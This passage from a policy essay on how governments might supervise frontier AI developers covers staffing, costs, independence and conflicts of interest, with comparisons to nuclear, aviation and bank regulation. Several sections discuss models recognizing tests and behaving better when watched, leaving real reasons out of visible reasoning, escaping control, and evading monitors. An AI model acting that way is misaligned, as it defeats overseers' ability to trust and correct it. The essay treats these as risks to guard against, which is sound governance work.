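| Who controls publication? | The NRC | Boeing and the FAA | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's redactions and the ban on results about internal-only models |
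| Who can stop the activity? | The NRC | The FAA | Anthropic | OpenAI |

METR and Transluce are more independent than Boeing's unit members, because the company they assess does not pay their salaries. They can also tell the public more than bank examiners can. But Boeing's unit members work under a government that can refuse to certify an airplane, and no US official has comparable power over a new AI model. The assessors' influence comes mainly from publicity, so restricting what they publish weakens them more than it would weaken a government supervisor.

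### No agreed measure of risk

Nuclear engineers can estimate how much a fault raises the chance of an accident. Without a similar measure, an AI supervisor could not calculate how much a gap in monitoring raised the chance of a catastrophe. It might therefore punish trivial faults and miss serious ones, or demand changes that did not reduce the risk.

Bank supervisors have a similar problem with governance, which they handle by asking managers to justify their decisions. An AI supervisor could start from the specific safety claims a developer makes. Apollo Research is testing four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not tried to undermine the company's control during internal use. A single well-documented counterexample would refute that claim, without anyone having to agree on a number for the overall risk.

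Failing to find a counterexample proves little if the search was short. A developer could also choose claims that are easy to defend, so the supervisor would need the power to add its own. The supervisor should be slower than the NRC to impose lasting penalties, because it could not show as clearly that they were proportionate.

### Change that outruns the supervisor

Reactors stay much the same for decades, while an AI developer can replace its best model within months. If a supervisor took as long as the NRC can to handle a serious finding, the model might already have a successor. METR published its opinion on Anthropic's mid-July models about 16 weeks later, on November 5.

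Rules go out of date sooner when technology changes fast, which is a reason to prefer supervision to detailed rules. But if a supervisor worked at the pace of bank examiners, its findings would mostly be out of date too. It would need a continuous flow of information and the power to order a short pause while it investigated. It could also require developers to give notice of large changes, such as starting a big training run or letting AI agents work with less human approval. The 737 MAX shows why the notice has to cover changes made after the first review.

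Six weeks or four months is enough time to examine one set of tests, but not to learn a company's habits or notice a slow decline, which are the main advantages of having people on site.

### Models that recognize a test

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which were designed to detect emissions tests, an AI model may learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it, and then behave better than it does in ordinary use. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of being evaluated or overseen affects how they behave. A pump does not work better when an inspector is watching, so nuclear inspectors have less experience with this problem.

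A plant's staff can behave better when they know an inspector is coming, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore forbids plants to announce that its inspectors are there. A supervisor of AI developers could similarly examine records of what models did during real work, when nothing marked the task as a test. It could also compare saved copies of a model from different stages of training, to see whether good behavior in tests appeared at the same time as the ability to recognize tests.

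None of these methods is foolproof, because a capable model might treat all its work as a possible test or leave its real reasons out of the reasoning that supervisors read. This problem weakens the case for regulation that depends on test scores more than it weakens the case for supervision. But it also means that an AI supervisor should trust a clean record less than a nuclear inspector would.

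### Secrets

Wills warns that supervisors could become a target for hackers because they know so much about the companies they supervise. A foreign government that could not break into a developer might find the regulator easier to break into. Leaks could also help competitors, and Anthropic gave that risk as its reason for redacting METR's report.

Supervisors can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. They would have little reason to take a copy of a model. Officials already handle secrets about nuclear security and which banks are close to failing, and they face criminal penalties for some leaks.

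A government supervisor could handle secret evidence better in one respect than an embedded assessor such as METR. If METR cannot publish its best evidence, outsiders have to take its conclusion partly on trust. A supervisor with legal powers could act on the same evidence and show it privately to a court or an oversight committee. The public would still see little of it, which is a reason to have independent people review the supervisor's decisions.

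### Arbitrary power

A company that lost its license to train frontier models could lose most of its value. Officials with the power to revoke licenses could favor one developer over another, or threaten a company whose products or managers displeased the government. The danger is greater in the United States since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president may be able to dismiss the head of a new AI agency who refuses to use the power this way. Wills adds that the agency might gradually extend its work from catastrophic risks to matters that other regulators handle better.

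This objection is harder to answer than the others because broad discretion is what makes supervision useful. The law could limit that discretion without abolishing it. An order to stop training might expire after 14 days unless an independent panel confirmed it, with written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. The statute could also list the dangers that justify such an order, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control over a model.

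A country could also begin by giving officials strong rights to information but only temporary powers to stop a developer's activities. Officials would then learn which interventions they need before legislators created a permanent license. A developer could ignore a serious warning once a temporary order expired, so the panel would have to be able to extend the order.

### Harms too large to learn from

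Regulators of banks, reactors and airliners have all learned from failures, but if an AI model caused a large enough catastrophe, there might be no chance to apply the lessons.

Developers can learn from smaller incidents. According to NPR, Altman made his promise of access after the details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field. METR, one of the groups that investigated the attack, read thousands of log entries. A supervisor could require developers to tell each other what caused such incidents, so that the rest could learn from one company's mistake.

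Supervisors could also test a developer's monitoring by staging harmless forbidden actions. Nuclear plants test their guards with mock attacks, and METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring in a similar way. If testers tried 50 forbidden actions and the monitors caught 45, the developer would learn that it misses about one in ten attempts of those kinds. It could then fix the gaps and repeat the test with new methods. These tests cover only attacks that the testers can think of, and a very capable model might find others.

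If a government thought the remaining danger was high enough, it would need to ban some activities until developers could show those activities were safe, rather than wait for a supervisor to object.

### Preparing society as well as the companies

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less emphasis on supervising developers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on changes in the technology. They therefore urge governments to reform their institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Resilience here means that organizations such as hospitals, banks and power companies can withstand misuse of AI and recover from it.

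Unlike supervision, resilience helps whatever the source of the danger. A supervisor in Washington could not inspect a foreign developer or control a model that people had already downloaded. But a hospital with secure software and working backups would be safer from an attack, whichever model the attacker used.

It would help much less if a model escaped its developer's control during training or internal use, since hospitals and banks would have no warning. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. That would happen inside the same few companies, so someone would have to be there to see it.

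The two approaches also support each other. Supervisors who knew about a model's new ability before its release could warn the organizations it threatened. Wills suggests they could also delay a release until critical institutions had time to adapt. If an upcoming model were unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software, for example, a two-month delay would help far more if hospitals had the staff and money to fix them.

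## Staffing, funding and independence for an AI supervisor

A supervisor could warn a hospital about a model's new ability only if its staff could recognize that ability before the release. The resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had full access but did not know what damage boric acid could do, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had only 24 engineers. Supervising five frontier AI developers would take roughly 160 to 230 people. They would cost $54 million to $76 million a year at a British bank regulator's average cost per employee, and about three and a half times as much if the government came close to matching developers' pay.

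### How many people

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people dedicated to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Staffing the supervision of five AI developers at the same level would take 75 to 100 people. The Fed's teams may have shrunk since then, as it planned in 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent. But in 2022 it had 15 people for Silicon Valley Bank, which was far smaller than those eight groups, and wanted 20.

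Supervisory teams dedicated to a single company also need help from subject specialists. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), which covers supervision of the largest banks, describes five shared programs alongside the dedicated teams: capital, liquidity, governance and controls, recovery and resolution, and monitoring and analysis. An AI supervisor would need a similar structure, with programs for different subjects.

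Only the top row of this table comes from a precedent. The other rows are assumptions, which a reader can change.

| Staff | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated teams | 15 to 20 for each of five developers | 75 | 100 |
| Shared specialists | 5 to 8 for each of six subjects | 30 | 48 |
| Horizontal reviewers | Two teams of 5 or 6, each examining one question at all five companies | 10 | 12 |
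| Security | Protecting the supervisor's own computers and secrets | 10 | 15 |
| Legal and enforcement | 2 or 3 for each developer | 10 | 15 |
| Managers and support | One for every five of the others | 27 | 38 |
| Total | | 162 | 228 |

The six subjects might be cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, developers' internal monitoring, automated research, and test design. The number of specialists is the least certain assumption, because nobody has done this work at this scale.

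Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the think tank Pour Demain recommended that the European Union have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is almost exactly the low total above, though the EU's job is different enough that the match may be a coincidence.

### What nuclear and aviation ratios would give

Other regulators' staffing leads to very different numbers:

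| Precedent | Staff per plant or company | For five developers |
|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | 2 | 10 |
| Federal Reserve dedicated teams | 15 to 20 | 75 to 100 |
| FAA's Boeing office | 45 | 225 |

The NRC can manage with two resident inspectors at a plant because it approved the design long ago, the plant changes slowly, and specialists visit for the harder inspections. After the 2026 cuts, baseline inspection of a typical site takes about 1,245 hours a year, less than one person's full-time work. AI models change much faster than nuclear plants, so supervisors of an AI developer would have to keep relearning what they were inspecting.

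About 1,500 Boeing employees did most of the checking for the FAA's 45 people, so the FAA's staffing was less generous than it looks. Copying this arrangement at five AI developers would mean 7,500 company employees making official findings. The FAA had about one engineer for every 60 members of the Boeing unit. If each AI developer had 300 such employees, the same ratio would give only 25 government engineers for all five companies.

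Banks are the closest match to AI, since their business also changes quickly and examiners mostly read records and question managers. But bank examiners use methods developed over decades, while AI supervisors would have to invent many of theirs. That is a reason to plan for the upper end of the range.

### More developers, faster releases and night cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so the supervisor might have twice as many companies to watch. The next table shows how that and two other changes would affect the total. Each figure includes one manager or support worker for every five other people.

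| Change | Assumption | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers instead of five | Each new one needs its own team and lawyers, but the shared groups stay the same size | 102 to 138 |
| Twice as many releases | Specialists spend half their time on new models | 18 to 29 |
| Round-the-clock incident cover | Two people are always on duty | 13 |

Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each person works about 1,700 hours, two posts need 11 people, or 13 with support. The supervisor could avoid most of that staffing by having people on call at home, but someone would then have to wake up and log in while an AI agent was attacking another company's computers.

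With all three changes, the total would be between 295 and 408. The number of developers makes by far the largest difference, although a small company could probably share a team with another.

Hiring more people may do little to speed up the testing of a new model. Britain's AI Security Institute, with roughly 100 employees, released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A small group can evidently work quickly when a developer cooperates, but understanding how the developer uses the model internally would take longer.

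### Pay and the cost to each developer

The Prudential Regulation Authority's budget, which includes technology and its share of the Bank of England's central services, is about £250,000 for each of its 1,385 staff. That is about $333,000 at $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, 162 people would cost $54 million a year and 228 would cost $76 million.

Many of the people an AI supervisor needs could earn far more elsewhere. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the AI Security Institute earn at most £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. The New York Times reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. These packages are hard to compare with a salary because they may include shares and cover several years, but $2 million a year would be about ten times the institute's maximum.

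The table below shows the cost of three pay policies. It counts all the shared specialists and half of the dedicated staff as technical, a total of 68 to 98 people, and adds the extra pay to the average cost.

| Extra pay for each technical employee | Total cost per year | Cost per developer, split equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | $54–76 million | $11–15 million |
| $500,000 | $88–125 million | $18–25 million |
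| $2 million | $190–272 million | $38–54 million |

The middle row seems the most sensible target. The institute has attracted good people for much less than developers offer, so matching developers' pay in full is probably unnecessary. But a supervisor that depends on unusually public-spirited applicants may struggle to fill 70 or 100 technical posts, or to keep people for more than a few years.

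None of these figures includes computing for tests, which could be expensive. The US government's counterpart to the AI Security Institute gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British body's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or $800,000 for each of roughly 100 employees. The amount per employee may be lower, because the AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff and also has policy and operations teams. Computing and outside research presumably account for much of the spending that doesn't go to staff. At $800,000 per employee, the new supervisor would cost $130 million to $182 million a year, or $26 million to $36 million for each developer.

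The largest developers could easily afford even the highest levy in the table, $54 million, which is 0.006 percent of the $900 billion that Anthropic could soon be worth. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's main duties begin, the same levy would be about 11 percent of annual revenue. A levy proportional to each company's revenue or AI spending would be fairer than equal shares.

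### The bodies that exist now

No existing body is large and powerful enough to supervise AI. The AI Security Institute comes closest in expertise. The British government has backed it with £360 million, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their best models.

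The European Union's AI Office has the legal powers but is still hiring. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The two units most responsible for enforcement had 71 people between them when the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). The total would then be about 111, between half and two-thirds of the estimate for five developers, though one of the units handles compliance with the AI Act more generally.

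The American body is the smallest. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its $10 million in funding would pay for about 30 people at the British regulator's average cost per employee, which is enough for two dedicated teams with no staff left over.

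In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis and authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. By the estimate above, $20 million would pay for about 60 people at ordinary cost, and $100 million would pay for a supervisor of five developers with some extra pay for technical staff.

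### Finding people who understand the models

A well-funded supervisor may still struggle to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in one year. At that rate, a new supervisor would need two and a half to three and a half years to fill its 68 to 98 technical posts, even if nobody left.

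A special pay scale is the most direct remedy, but it would have to cover enough people, and the House bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the American center may hire. Obernolte tried to remove that limit too, and again withdrew his amendment. Paying engineers more could annoy the lawyers and examiners who work beside them, but that is a smaller problem for an agency than having a team that cannot interpret the evidence.

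Secondments bring in people for a year or two while they keep their old jobs. They work well when the people come from a university, an intelligence agency or another regulator. An engineer on loan from OpenAI would have a conflict of interest in supervising OpenAI or its four competitors, so could not work on any of the five. Developers' employees could still train the supervisor's staff, as long as they saw no confidential files.

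Outside experts can cover subjects that come up only occasionally. The EU's AI Office can already consult a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). But Lawfare warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. A supervisor that hired METR or Apollo Research would draw on the same few people who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement. The supervisor should pay these experts itself, unlike the British bank supervisor, which usually lets the bank hire the expert.

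### Using AI to supervise AI

Tarullo suggests that AI may ultimately be the best hope for bank supervision, because a purpose-built model might supply analysis that agencies lack the staff to provide for thousands of smaller banks. Unlike the Fed's present models, it would process text as well as numbers, including banks' own communications. He admits the idea is speculative and would start with trial runs or simulated examinations, using the system to guide the whole program only after a long record of success.

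The case for using AI to read company records is stronger with AI developers, whose agents produce more logs and transcripts than any team could read. But the best models for this work come from the companies under supervision. A developer could see the supervisor's questions, change the model without notice or withdraw it during a dispute. The model might also overlook faults in records of its own behavior, whether or not anyone at the company intended this.

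Governments are already accepting donated access to AI models from the companies that build them. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. This gift may be harmless because the laboratory will not supervise either company, but a supervisor should pay for its tools.

The supervisor should run its AI tools on computers it controls and never rely on a company's own model alone to examine that company. Using models from two developers would cost more, and the models might still share some blind spots. To check whether a tool misses more faults in its maker's records, staff could hide 20 known faults in test records from the maker and 20 in test records from other companies. If the tool found 18 of the faults at the other companies but only 12 at its maker, staff should stop using it on the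 maker's files until they knew why. Because the trial is small, they would then need to repeat it with more faults.

### Staff who own shares

AI supervisors will often recruit people who have worked for a developer and may still own part of it. Few bank examiners have ever had as much money in one company as these recruits could. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, so if it grew to $900 billion, a $10,000 stake from that time would be worth $2.25 million before dilution by new shares.

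Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic. He made what he called the "expensive" choice to sell his stake after he joined the institute.

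The supervisor should require all staff to sell their stakes in AI companies, as Hogarth did. Barring staff from working on companies whose shares they own is not enough, because someone with a stake in one developer also gains when a competitor has to delay a model. The requirement should therefore cover shares in every developer, and probably in the large companies that invest in them.

This will put off some of the best candidates, especially those with unvested shares or shares in a private company that they cannot easily sell. The supervisor could let new staff keep their shares until the next opportunity to sell, and keep them off casework until then. It could not expect everyone to comply, since some NRC employees held forbidden securities despite a similar ban. But a private developer knows who its shareholders are, so comparing its list with the supervisor's staff once a year would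 take little work, and any match would show that the ban had failed.

### A small community of experts

Nearly everyone who understands frontier models well has worked for a developer, collaborated with one or made friends at one. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Their experience is a large part of the institute's value, but it could also lead them to share their former colleagues' outlook.

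MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed Collin Burns as director of the American center after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and by November the center still had no permanent head. A supervisor that refused everyone with such a past would lose most of its best candidates. If the rule is unwritten, officials can also apply it selectively, depending on which company a candidate worked for.

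A published rule could instead bar staff from examining their former employer for, say, two years, and apply equally to all developers. If 10 of the 40 specialists had recently left one company, only 30 could examine it, so the supervisor would need spare staff. The supervisor should also limit the share of any team that comes from one developer and have people from other fields, such as nuclear safety or banking, review the team's conclusions.

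Staff who leave the supervisor to work for developers pose the same problem in reverse. A long ban on such moves would hurt recruitment even more than in banking, because the field has so few employers. The supervisor could instead recheck the recent files of anyone who joins a company they examined. This safeguard would be too weak if the people who left had consistently been more lenient than their colleagues, or if most of a team left for the company it had supervised.

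### A levy on five companies

The British bank supervisor collects fees from 1,254 firms. An AI supervisor might collect them from only five companies, each paying for 32 to 46 posts. If one merged with another, moved abroad or fell below the legal threshold, the supervisor would have to cut staff or charge the remaining four 25 percent more. A company could use that prospect as a threat without mentioning a particular investigation.

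OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the American center more money and support, according to ABC News. A developer may prefer one competent tester to several poor ones, so OpenAI's request does not mean the center has been captured. But a supervisor's budget should not depend on whether it pleases those who pay for it.

The law could fix the total levy for five years, divide it among developers by a formula and require payment in advance. A reserve equal to a year's spending would keep the supervisor running if it lost a payer, though the government would have to provide at least $54 million to $76 million at the start. Developers would fairly object that a guaranteed budget also protects a wasteful agency, so outside auditors should examine its spending. The arrangement would have failed if a team shrank soon after the company it supervised complained, or if the supervisor began discussing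 its budget with the companies before deciding what to examine.

### Governments that buy and promote AI

The October announcement of more money for Britain's AI Security Institute also included another £60 million for a fund that invests directly in British AI companies. The Treasury presented safety work partly as a way to give investors confidence. Both goals can be reasonable, but a minister who is responsible for both may not welcome a finding that embarrasses a company the state partly owns.

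The conflict is sharper in the United States. President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" shortly after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Commerce Secretary had already invited two White House officials to help run CAISSI, and the administration planned to move three of the center's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to those two officials (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information). Supporters argue this could bring the center more attention and money. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings to help the industry. The center has already stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

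A government can also use its position as a customer to punish a developer. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no organization doing business with the US military could do business with the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* says the restriction went beyond the department's authority and that no other AI company had faced an equivalent one. Anthropic challenged the restriction in court. If the same officials had controlled a safety supervisor, they could have delayed the company's next model and given safety as the reason.

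The supervisor should therefore sit outside any department that buys, funds or promotes AI, and should record every approach from such a department. It would lose some influence as a result and get classified information about threats more slowly. In the United States, where a president may be able to dismiss the agency's head, the supervisor would have to rely more on publication to protect its independence. The law could require it to publish a summary of each examination within 60 days, allowing narrow redactions for secrets but giving ministers and presidents no power to delay publication.

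A missed deadline would be an early, visible sign that the safeguard was failing. Unequal treatment would be harder to see because two developers seldom have exactly the same fault. Every two years, reviewers from outside the government could sample similar faults and compare how quickly and severely the supervisor had acted against companies with and without government contracts.
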